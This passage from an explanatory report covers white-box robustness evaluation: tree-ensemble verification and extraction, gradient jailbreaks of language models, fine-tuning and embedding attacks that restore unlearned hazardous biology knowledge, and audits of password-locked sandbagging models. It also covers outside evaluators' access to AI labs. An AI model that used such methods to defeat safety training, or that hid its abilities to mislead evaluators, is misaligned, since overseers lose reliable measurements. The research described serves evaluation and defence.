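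The owner also has to choose the budget before training. If an auditor later tests a larger budget, some thresholds may be too close together and the fast check may no longer be exact. The auditor then has to use a slower method or ask for a new model.

### Sensitivity and glitches

Robust accuracy covers only the inputs in a test set. An auditor may also want to know whether a certain kind of failure can occur for any possible input, including people who have not applied yet. This can be easy to check for a single tree. A program can find out whether sex can change a decision by comparing every pair of leaves with different labels and checking whether two people who differ only in sex could reach one leaf each. A tree with 500 leaves has at most 124,750 pairs to check.

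*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (2025) proves that the same question is NP-hard for an ensemble. The paper also accounts for the model's confidence in its output, which is useful because two applicants with scores of −0.01 and +0.01, on either side of a decision boundary, are weaker evidence of a problem than a confident refusal paired with a confident approval.

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) looks for glitches, which are small regions where a model's output jumps one way and then back again. The leaf described earlier, which approved incomes between 41,200 and 41,201 while all its neighbours refused, is an example. Any loan model has a boundary between approval and refusal, so an applicant close to it isn't necessarily a sign of a fault. It is much harder to defend a model that refuses an applicant, approves the same applicant with slightly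 more income, and refuses again with slightly more still.

Finding a glitch in an ensemble is NP-complete, and the paper uses an integer program to search for glitches in boosted trees. Developers can prevent some glitches during training. XGBoost, for example, has an option that stops the score from falling as a chosen feature rises. With that option set for income, extra income can't turn an approval back into a refusal.

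### What a change costs the attacker

All the distances used so far treat features alike once the evaluator has scaled them, although real attackers find some features much easier to change than others. Suppose incomes in a loan dataset range from 0 to 200,000 and ages from 18 to 98, and the evaluator scales both to between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 0.05 then allows income to change by up to 10,000 and age by up to four years. An applicant might overstate their income by 10,000, but they can't choose their real age, though they could lie about their birth date if the lender doesn't check it.

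The choice of distance can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model refuses an applicant for being ten months too young, a scaled distance of about 0.01. Another refuses the same applicant for an income 8,000 too low, a distance of 0.04. Under L∞, the second model looks four times as robust. But if the lender verifies ages and not incomes, the second model is much easier to fool.

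The size of the budget needs a similar justification. *Verifiable Learning* used much smaller budgets for web spam than for images, partly because models trained on the spam dataset would be too fragile to use under larger ones. This is reasonable for comparing verification programs, but a robust accuracy of 82% at a budget of 0.0006 is weak evidence of how a model would perform against real spammers, who may be able to change their pages far more than that with almost no effort.

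*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, by Yizheng Chen and colleagues (first released in 2019), builds these costs into training. The researchers use knowledge of the task to set separate limits on how far an attacker could raise or lower each feature. Training then chooses thresholds that still work well when attackers change their inputs within those limits. On a Twitter spam detector, this made evasion 10.6 times as costly as evading the baseline model. The method also gave higher accuracy, fewer false alarms and better resistance to attack, as measured by cost, than robust training with an L∞ budget. The 10.6 figure depends on the researchers' estimates of what each change costs a spammer, which are harder to check than a distance.

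Separate limits for each feature need not make verification harder, because the inputs an attacker can reach still form a box and the exact methods for L∞ budgets still apply. A total budget that the attacker can divide among features makes verification harder for the same reason that an L1 or L2 budget does. Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program can handle one version of this, in which changing a feature uses a fixed amount of the budget and that amount can differ between features.

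Realistic limits on the attacker could even make large-spread training less restrictive, because the thresholds have to be far apart only on features the attacker can change. If applicants can't change their recorded age, the age thresholds can be any distance apart.

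## Language models: tests that use the weights

The methods described so far measure how much an input must change before a model makes an error. This works for pixels and incomes because they are numbers, which a tester can change by small, measurable amounts. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tester can replace, delete or add tokens, but can't change one by a small amount.

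### What a gradient can tell a tester about text

A language model converts each token into an embedding, usually a list of thousands of numbers, and does all its later calculations with the embeddings. A tester with the weights can compute a gradient for an embedding as easily as for a pixel. But following that gradient almost always leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any token.

Suppose an embedding is a single number e, and the tester wants to lower a score of e² − e. The current word is at 0, and the vocabulary has two possible replacements, at 0.8 and 2. The gradient at 0 is −1, so the predicted drop in the score is 0.8 for the first replacement and 2 for the second. The first actually lowers the score by 0.16, and the second raises it by 2. The score is lowest at 0.5, where there is no word. The gradient therefore only suggests which replacement may help, and the tester has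 to run the model to find out. The tester can't try every text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ texts of 20 tokens.

There is also no agreed measure of a small change to a prompt. Adding the word "not" changes one token and can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a distance limit makes less sense for language models than for images. With images, the limit keeps the correct label the same, since changing a picture of a cat into one of a dog isn't an interesting attack. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't want it to give a dangerous answer to any input, so the minimal perturbation r* has no obvious meaning. Evaluators who want a budget have to define their own, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) does before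 it defines any measure of robustness.

Failures are also harder to recognise than an image classifier's wrong label, because somebody has to judge whether a paragraph is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues note that many of these automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, even if it is harmless.

### Text attacks that missed known failures

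*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing white-box text attacks, ARCA and GBDA. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens and had to make a model produce toxic words. In the easier of two settings, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, and 61% of the time on LLaMA. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful text, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time. GBDA did worse on all three models.

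Vicuna might have been robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to find its failures. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 and ordinary text to build test cases that were known to have a solution, so any failure would show a weakness in the attack. For example, GPT-2 nearly always follows a famous person's first name with the surname, but in a few contexts it produces something else, such as a closing bracket. The researchers found such contexts by brute force, trying up to a million for each case. They then tested whether each attack could find any context that led to the same rare continuation.

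| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Known solutions thus serve roughly the same purpose for text attacks as exact solvers do for attacks on tree ensembles. The test was demanding because the attacks had to control the output from a distance, which they weren't designed to do. It also used only GPT-2, although that model should be easier to attack than Vicuna. The result shows that the failed attacks were almost no evidence that Vicuna was robust, though it doesn't show that Vicuna was fragile.

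Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. Pixels are close to continuous, so the researchers could compute a gradient through the whole system and use PGD. The attack succeeded every time on all four models they tested. The average L2 change to the image ranged from 0.86 for a model called LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. (The paper describes LLaVA as ten times as vulnerable as the others, but these averages suggest a factor of three to five.)

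Multimodal models convert an image into embeddings and pass them to the language model, so successful image attacks showed that some embeddings could make a safety-trained language model produce harmful text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack could do the same. The image attacks didn't guarantee this, because an image's embeddings needn't match those of any text. Within weeks, however, Andy Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture with GCG, a gradient-guided text attack that usually succeeded against Vicuna.

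Text attacks have kept improving since, and AI agents now contribute to that progress. But Rando and colleagues describe searches over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random search. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. They generally recommend search, reinforcement learning and human testers instead, all of which can succeed where gradient methods fail. A failed gradient attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on an ordinary image classifier.

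### Changing the model instead of the text

A tester who has the weights can avoid the problem of discrete text by changing the model's internal numbers directly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, call such tests "model tampering attacks". There are three main kinds:

| Test | What the tester changes | What a success shows |
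|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The numbers that represent the prompt | Some embeddings produce the output, though perhaps no text has those embeddings |
| Activation | The intermediate values at a later layer | The layers after that point can still produce the output |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through a little extra training | The model is close to one that produces the output |

These tests aren't white-box attacks in the strict sense, because they don't look for a failing input. Rando and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning test would be trivial for an image classifier, since anyone could train the classifier to get every answer wrong. The test is more useful for a language model whose developer has tried to suppress something, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. The tester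 wants to know whether the knowledge is gone or merely unused.

Questions and answers alone can't show whether unlearning has removed a model's knowledge or only hidden it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) that black-box tests measure a model's propensity to use its knowledge, and so miss knowledge that is hidden. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues. After unlearning, a model answered 29.9% of hazardous biology questions correctly, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned it on just five examples of material it was supposed to keep, and its accuracy rose to 62.4%, almost the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. Five examples could hardly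 have taught it the answers to over a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

### Can tampering predict unseen text attacks?

Che and colleagues ran the largest early comparison of tampering with ordinary text attacks. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight unlearning methods to its knowledge of biology that could be misused. They saved eight versions at different stages of each method and added one public model, which made 65. They then ran 11 attacks on each model. Five worked through text, and six changed embeddings, activations or weights. These are the scores on the biology questions for the original model and for the best version from some of the methods:

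| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought back almost all the knowledge after representation rerouting. An evaluator who relied on the text attacks would have concluded that the method had removed nearly all of it. TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, seems to have held up much better, but it also damaged the model badly. The TAR model scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original.

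Fine-tuning was also cheap. A single training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The gradient-guided text attacks ran the model thousands of times. (Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.)

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so these results measure a real threat. Che and colleagues also tested whether developers could use tampering to learn if a model is vulnerable to text attacks that nobody has invented yet. They used the five text attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones. For each model, they compared the best of the five with the better of two kinds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

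A harder test used an attack that the UK AI Security Institute kept private from the researchers outside it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

Fine-tuning usually gave a cautious estimate of how much a text attack could recover. Milder tampering was more useful for predicting which models were most vulnerable. The success of embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning (removing the least important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text all correlated with the success of the text attacks. Only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still correlated clearly with the success of the private attack. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result of any text attack from the results of four other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

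These predictions are not guaranteed to hold. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but a model that resists a particular fine-tuning run may still fail on some text, as the exceptions among the 65 models show. The estimate can also be much too high. For representation rerouting, the best text attack and the best tampering attack differed by 38 points, and nobody knows how much of that gap a better text attack could close.

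The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because all 65 models come from the same original model and most are successive versions of one another. The predictions didn't carry over well to a different task, the Institute's own biology evaluation, where most tampering results added little to what the models' ordinary scores predicted. Che and colleagues repeated the work with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests or, in one case, to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the text attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

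*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the vulnerability extends to other models. It ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 40 settings for each pair of attack and model. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

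The limit on lost ability matters because a model that complies with every request but gets most answers wrong is probably not much help to anyone who wants to cause harm. Without the limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%.

This is good evidence that the vulnerability isn't peculiar to Llama-3-8B. It is weaker evidence that tampering can be used to predict text attacks, which Hossain and colleagues did not test. They also found that, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the embedding attack was considerably milder than fine-tuning, so a tester who tried only the embedding attack could underestimate what fine-tuning would do.

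### Did the capability remain, or did the test add it?

A successful tampering test may have added the capability to the model, although the result is usually interpreted as showing that the model already had it.

This objection applies most strongly to embedding tests. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) freely set the embeddings of a few extra tokens. One such token could make a model produce a string of 150 random characters, and ten could make it produce more than 400, though the model can't have learned these strings in training. The tester can in effect write the answer into the embedding, because a single embedding in the models they used has 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits if each number takes 16 bits, while 150 random characters contain only about 1,000 bits.

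Chen and colleagues also tried facts about fictional authors, which researchers had invented to test unlearning. A Llama 2 model that had never seen these facts needed 3.07 extra tokens on average to produce them. A version trained on the facts needed 2.95, and versions that had then unlearned them needed between 3.06 and 3.40. These differences were too small to show whether a model still held the facts or had never learned them.

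Limiting the tester can make embedding tests more informative. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeeded, whatever the defence. To compare defences, the researchers let the attack control only a small share of each embedding, for example 112 of its 3,584 numbers. This is another perturbation budget, but it limits how much information the tester can add and is unrelated to the prompt's meaning.

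Fine-tuning can also add information. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors in the dataset of fictional authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, although the model is older than the dataset and could not have contained information about them. The questions apparently contained patterns that revealed the answers. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester might have concluded that it still contained information about the authors.

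Optimised text may also supply the answers itself. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token text can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the correct answers in one well-known unlearning test. This shows only that the text could contain the answers, but their experiment gives stronger evidence. A copy of a small Llama model had memorised the test questions, and they optimised a text on that copy. Adding the text to the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

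Feng and colleagues therefore want tests to add as little information as possible. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) similarly requires that the fine-tuning data contain no direct information about the test questions. Another check is to run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge, as Chen and colleagues did. If that model improves as much as the unlearned model, the result does not show whether the unlearned model retained any of the knowledge.

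A fine-tuning test may also fail to recover knowledge only because the tester chose the wrong examples. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few examples of the forgotten material, or of related material, fully restored what models had unlearned, but fine-tuning on irrelevant data did not. The paper also suggests that unlearning can make the gradients that guide text attacks uninformative. This resembles gradient masking in image models and could help explain why text attacks miss knowledge that fine-tuning recovers.

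In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their ability on certain tests unless the input contained a password. Another team had to work out which models did this. It classified one model correctly using prompts and measurements of the models' activations, and two when it could also fine-tune the models.

Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every model that was hiding its ability, so it worked well here for measuring what a model could do. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to restore than those a model hides for other reasons.

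### Does the speed of recovery show what remains?

Many evaluators measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a capability, assuming that slower recovery means the model retains less of the capability. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, showing that two models can give identical outputs for every input and still learn at different speeds.

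Suppose two models each multiply their input by two weights, a and b. The first has a = b = 1 and the second has a = 4 and b = 0.25, so both return the input unchanged. A small training step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first model and about 16 for the second. The second model therefore starts learning about eight times as fast, although neither contains more knowledge than the other.

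Rosati and colleagues tested this on two models with 6.9 billion parameters. The developers of these models had removed hazardous biology from the training data of one and left it in for the other. Rosati's team rescaled some of the weights without changing what either model computed, then fine-tuned the models on biology questions, with three runs for each version:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
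|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the unfiltered model also made it recover more slowly than the filtered one. The unfiltered model normally took a median of 125 training steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 150 for the filtered model. After rescaling, the unfiltered model took 225. An evaluator who compared the rescaled model with the ordinary filtered one would have concluded that the model trained on hazardous biology was more resistant.

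Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to fine-tuning once testers account for this, but their results better support a weaker claim. On new questions, which test recovered knowledge better, rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. With only three runs, the remaining six points could be a real effect of filtering or chance. But the speed of recovery clearly depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on what the model has learned, so a tester who uses it to compare two models should first try rescaling both.

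## From a white-box result to a deployed system

A successful white-box attack proves that an error-causing input exists, but an outsider still has to find that input and get it through to the deployed system. Some researchers therefore argue that white-box results overstate the real danger, because the attacks need the model's parameters and outsiders hardly ever have them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this argument about network intrusion detection systems. It points out that real attackers don't have a deployed detector's gradients and that these systems weren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, which makes the attacks even less practical.

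The argument depends on the parameters staying secret and on nobody being able to find the errors without them. Each assumption holds for only some systems.

### When the parameters get out

Some companies publish the models they deploy. Gmail's malware scanner uses a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type, then passes the attachment to a specialised detector. Google had released Magika publicly, so researchers could compute its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika 90% of the time. The file then went to the wrong detector, which let the researchers send malware through Gmail. Google has since deployed a more robust version, and an attack that changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time.

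Other models leak, and Casper and colleagues give the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example. Attackers may also get parameters from the hardware. *TrEEStealer* (2026) steals decision trees from an enclave, a protected part of a processor, using traces that the computation leaves outside it.

An attacker who can't get the parameters can try a transfer attack, which may need only one submission to the target. But in the experiments described earlier, a transfer attack that usually fooled an undefended image model rarely fooled an adversarially trained one. Keeping the parameters secret therefore protects a fairly robust model much better than a fragile one.

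### Recovering a model from its answers

Attackers can sometimes recover a model's parameters by sending it queries, which is called model extraction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) tested this on models like those that Amazon, Google and other companies hosted for their customers. Most of these services returned a confidence value with each label. For a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, these values let an attacker recover the weights in the same way as for the linear loan model earlier. Recovering them took 41 queries on average in the paper's experiments.

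This doesn't work for a decision tree, whose output changes only in jumps. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the label and confidence value together as a name for the leaf. Take the small loan tree from earlier, which refuses incomes of 0.50 or less and otherwise approves applicants with debts of 0.40 or less. Their path-finding attack works as follows:

1. Send any input, such as an income of 0.62 and a debt of 0.35. Suppose the answer is "approve, 91%".
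2. Set one feature to its lowest and then its highest value. An income of 0 gives "refuse, 83%", which is a different leaf, so there is a threshold somewhere between 0 and 0.62. An income of 1 gives "approve, 91%" again. Since a leaf is a box, every income from 0.62 to 1 must reach the same leaf.
3. Find the threshold by repeated halving. About ten queries place it at 0.50, to within 0.001.
4. Do the same for the other features, then send an input from each newly discovered leaf. Stop when no new leaves appear.

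This search could also find the very narrow approving leaf that evenly spaced income queries missed earlier. If the refusing leaves on either side have different confidence values, the attacker knows there is a boundary between them and keeps halving the interval until a query falls in the approving leaf. This doesn't contradict the finite-query argument, because the attacker can tell the leaves apart and knows that the model is a tree.

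A faster version uses incomplete inputs. BigML, one of the services, accepted inputs with missing features and returned the answer stored at the node where the missing feature stopped the computation. An empty input therefore stops at the top node. The attacker fills in one feature at a time, and only the feature that the top node tests lets the input move further down. The attacker then repeats this at each lower node. These are the query counts for some public trees from BigML:

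| Tree | Leaves | Queries with complete inputs | Queries with incomplete inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 1,722 | 1,150 |
| Medical Cover | 49 | 5,966 | 1,788 |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 31,956 | 7,390 |
| Email Spam | 219 | 42,324 | 21,808 |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 101,057 | 29,609 |

With incomplete inputs, the copy of the spam tree matched the original on 99.7% of test inputs, and the other four copies matched their originals on every test input. Tramèr and colleagues also ran the attack online against a German Credit tree they had set up in their own BigML account, which took about ten and a half minutes. At BigML's minimum charges, 1,150 queries cost between roughly $0.12 and $5.75.

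The attack does worse when many leaves return the same label and confidence. A tree trained on a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of the two, and the version of the attack that uses complete inputs produced a copy that agreed with the original on 92% of test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to extract trees from labels alone. The attack also covers only single trees. In an ensemble, each score comes from a combination of leaves, and there can be far more combinations than leaves.

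Neural networks are harder to copy exactly, but an attacker may not need an exact copy. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. An attacker can run PGD on such a copy and then check each result with one query to the original. If the original also misclassifies the result, the distance between that result and the input is an upper bound on the original's r*. A certificate for the copy may not hold for the original, because the two models could disagree in some small region near the input.

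Even a rough copy of a model can save an attacker many queries. Tramèr and colleagues partly extracted a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training data. An earlier attack that relied on queries alone would have needed about 800,000.

Researchers have extracted much less from production language models. The last layer of these models turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h patterns. An attacker who collects more than h lists can count the independent patterns, which reveals h, and can then work out the layer, up to a change of coordinates. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this for two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering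 its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The last layer alone isn't enough for a white-box attack, because the gradient for a prompt also depends on all the earlier layers.

### What real attackers do

The best-known case against relying on gradient attacks is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues. They could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients to attack a real system, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). The attackers they studied used simple tactics, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo on a phishing site to get past a detector that looked for it. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to choose threat models that account for what an attack costs.

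The lack of known gradient attacks is fairly weak evidence on its own. A company that catches an evasive file usually can't tell whether the attacker used gradients, random changes or luck, and it never sees the files that escape detection completely. The case studies are better evidence, because they show that simple methods often work. Somebody who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has little reason to do anything more difficult. That could change as AI agents get better at writing attacks, since the need for expertise is a large part of the difficulty.

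Testers should therefore include crude attacks as well as gradient attacks. A blurred logo may change many pixels by far more than 4/255, so a model certified for that budget could still miss it. A white-box result can also understate the danger if its budget leaves out the changes that attackers actually make.

But white-box tests can be useful even if no attacker ever computes a gradient. The researchers who attacked Magika considered an attacker who, instead of using gradients, tries random changes and keeps the best one. That attacker could find the same errors, but more slowly. Gradients therefore let an evaluator quickly find errors that such an attacker could find given more time.

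### What surrounds the model

Most deployed models operate alongside other measures, such as input filters, query limits, regular updates or human review of decisions. A white-box test of the model alone does not account for these measures.

Query limits can make some attacks impractical. The label-only attack on an image network described earlier needed a median of 2.7 million queries. At 100 queries a day per account, that would take 74 years with one account, although an attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish in 27 days. A query limit doesn't change r*, however, and it gives little protection against an attacker who has found an adversarial input on a copy of the model and needs to submit it only once.

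An attack computed on one version of a model may fail after an update. An input that fooled the old model is only a transfer attack on the retrained one, and the 2023 paper on intrusion detectors found that continuous retraining could make attacks less effective even without adversarial training. Certificates also no longer apply after an update, because they cover only the old parameters.

The rest of the system can also create errors. In the Gmail case, a specialised detector might have caught the malware if Magika had sent the file to it. A tester who examined only the detectors would have missed the problem.

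Testing only the complete system doesn't show which part blocked an attack. If only a filter stopped it, the model may fail as soon as somebody bypasses the filter or uses the model in another product. Evaluators should therefore report separate results for the model and the system.

### One credit model and three questions

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with boosted trees. Applicants state their income and monthly expenses, the lender checks income against payslips, and staff review some approvals. An evaluator takes 1,000 applications that the model correctly rejects and assumes applicants might overstate their income or understate their expenses by up to 10%.

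The developer wants to know where this version of the model is weak. Given the parameters, an exact solver finds changes that would get 180 of the refused applications approved, proves that no such changes exist for 790, and runs out of time on the other 30. Between 79% and 82% of the refusals therefore hold. The solver's output also lists the thresholds each change crosses, which helps the developer decide what to fix.

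The regulator wants to know how well the whole process works, so the evaluator sends the 180 altered applications through a test copy of it. The payslip check and the reviewers stop all but 18. This suggests that 98.2% of the refusals hold, which is an overestimate because the solver did not account for the payslip check. It often changed the income when a change in expenses would also have worked. When the evaluator runs the solver again with the income fixed, it finds approvals for 45 applications, including the earlier 18, and 40 of them get past the reviewers, so at most 96% of the refusals hold. An attack on a system has to be adapted to all the checks in that system, just as an attack on a defence has to be adapted to that defence.

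The 790 certificates also cover the whole process if the other steps pass the stated figures to the model unchanged and can only turn approvals into refusals. If staff can overturn a refusal, the certificates cover only the model.

The regulator also has to confirm that the lender uses the model the evaluator tested, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the parameter files and rerunning a sample of past decisions. A limited number of queries can't show that an applicant's sex can never change a decision. To establish that, the regulator needs the parameters or a proof it can check.

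An attacker has to decide whether a false application is worth the money. Suppose each attempt costs $100 for a forged identity and a successful one brings in a $10,000 loan. An evaluator simulates an attacker who doesn't have the parameters and understates the expenses by 10% every time, and 5 of the 1,000 applications succeed. Each success then costs $20,000, so the fraud doesn't pay. An attacker with the parameters would submit only the 45 applications that the solver found, and 40 would succeed, at about $113 per success. In this example the white-box result greatly overstates the danger while the parameters remain secret, but describes it well once they leak.

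### The case for giving auditors more access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and they distinguish several levels:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens |
| De facto white-box | Run any white-box test through an interface, but not copy the parameters |
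| White-box | See and copy the parameters, compute gradients and fine-tune the model |
| Outside-the-box | See the code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds of access, so an auditor could have either the training data or the weights without the other. In the loan example, the evaluator needed to know about the payslip check as well as the parameters.

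One argument for white-box attacks is that they are stronger and more efficient. Another is that white-box and black-box attacks are likely to find different failures. Black-box attacks on language models often produce natural-sounding prompts, while gradient-guided attacks tend to produce gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try.

Another argument for white-box access is that it can help an auditor rule out a behavior, such as a chatbot adapting its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples and look for a pattern, but one with access to the activations can train a small classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do it, the chatbot probably isn't using that information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and one failed classifier would not be proof.

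For language models, the prospect of stronger attacks is the weakest reason to give auditors more access. Casper and colleagues themselves describe some black-box attacks on these models as competitive, and gradient attacks on text are still unreliable. Better reasons are that auditors could run fine-tuning tests and study a filter separately from the model.

Developers' main objection is that auditors could leak valuable information. Stolen weights could help competitors and people who want to misuse the model. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (carried by The Indian Express) that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working on their premises might take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters also reported that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working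 at two companies at once.

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. The technical safeguard is de facto white-box access through an API. In one version, auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, write tests on these, then submit the tests to run on the real model. The physical safeguard is a secure room at the developer's site, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. The legal safeguards come from financial auditing and include confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest.

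These measures should work well against simple copying, but an API that allows flexible tests can still leak the parameters. For example, Casper and colleagues note that if an interface returns weights multiplied by activations, an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights. They want a process for settling disputes over such requests. They also argue that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another.

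Some objections have motives other than security. Casper and colleagues point out that a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and perhaps lead to legal liability. These motives can be hard to separate from real concern about secrets, because the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk may also be what a company regards as valuable intellectual property.

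### What outside evaluators get now

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most powerful models to bring in independent evaluators in many cases and give them adequate access. Developers can provide some of this access through an API or on their own hardware, so the code doesn't guarantee every evaluator access to the weights or gradients.

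Anthropic went further in October 2026. According to its post "An update on independent evaluators", it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other firms. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details when the stakes justify it.

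Neither article mentions weights or gradients, and neither does Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the announcement at some length. METR might be able to run tests that use gradients if the risk assessment teams can. But METR probably cannot inspect the weights freely, because the number and sizes of the weight matrices would reveal much of the architecture.

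OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" followed in November 2026. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of resources that assessors may receive, including "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data". A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters from a point in training, so this could mean the weights. The descriptions of the individual assessments suggest narrower access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes passages in which METR's access includes "sampling relevant checkpoints", which means getting outputs from them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints. Both organisations get black-box access to unreleased models and a good deal of outside-the-box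 access.

Goodfire is the clearest exception, because its researchers will analyse the models' internals, which requires access to at least the activations. The quoted passages don't mention gradients or permission to copy weights. Goodfire's work is also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

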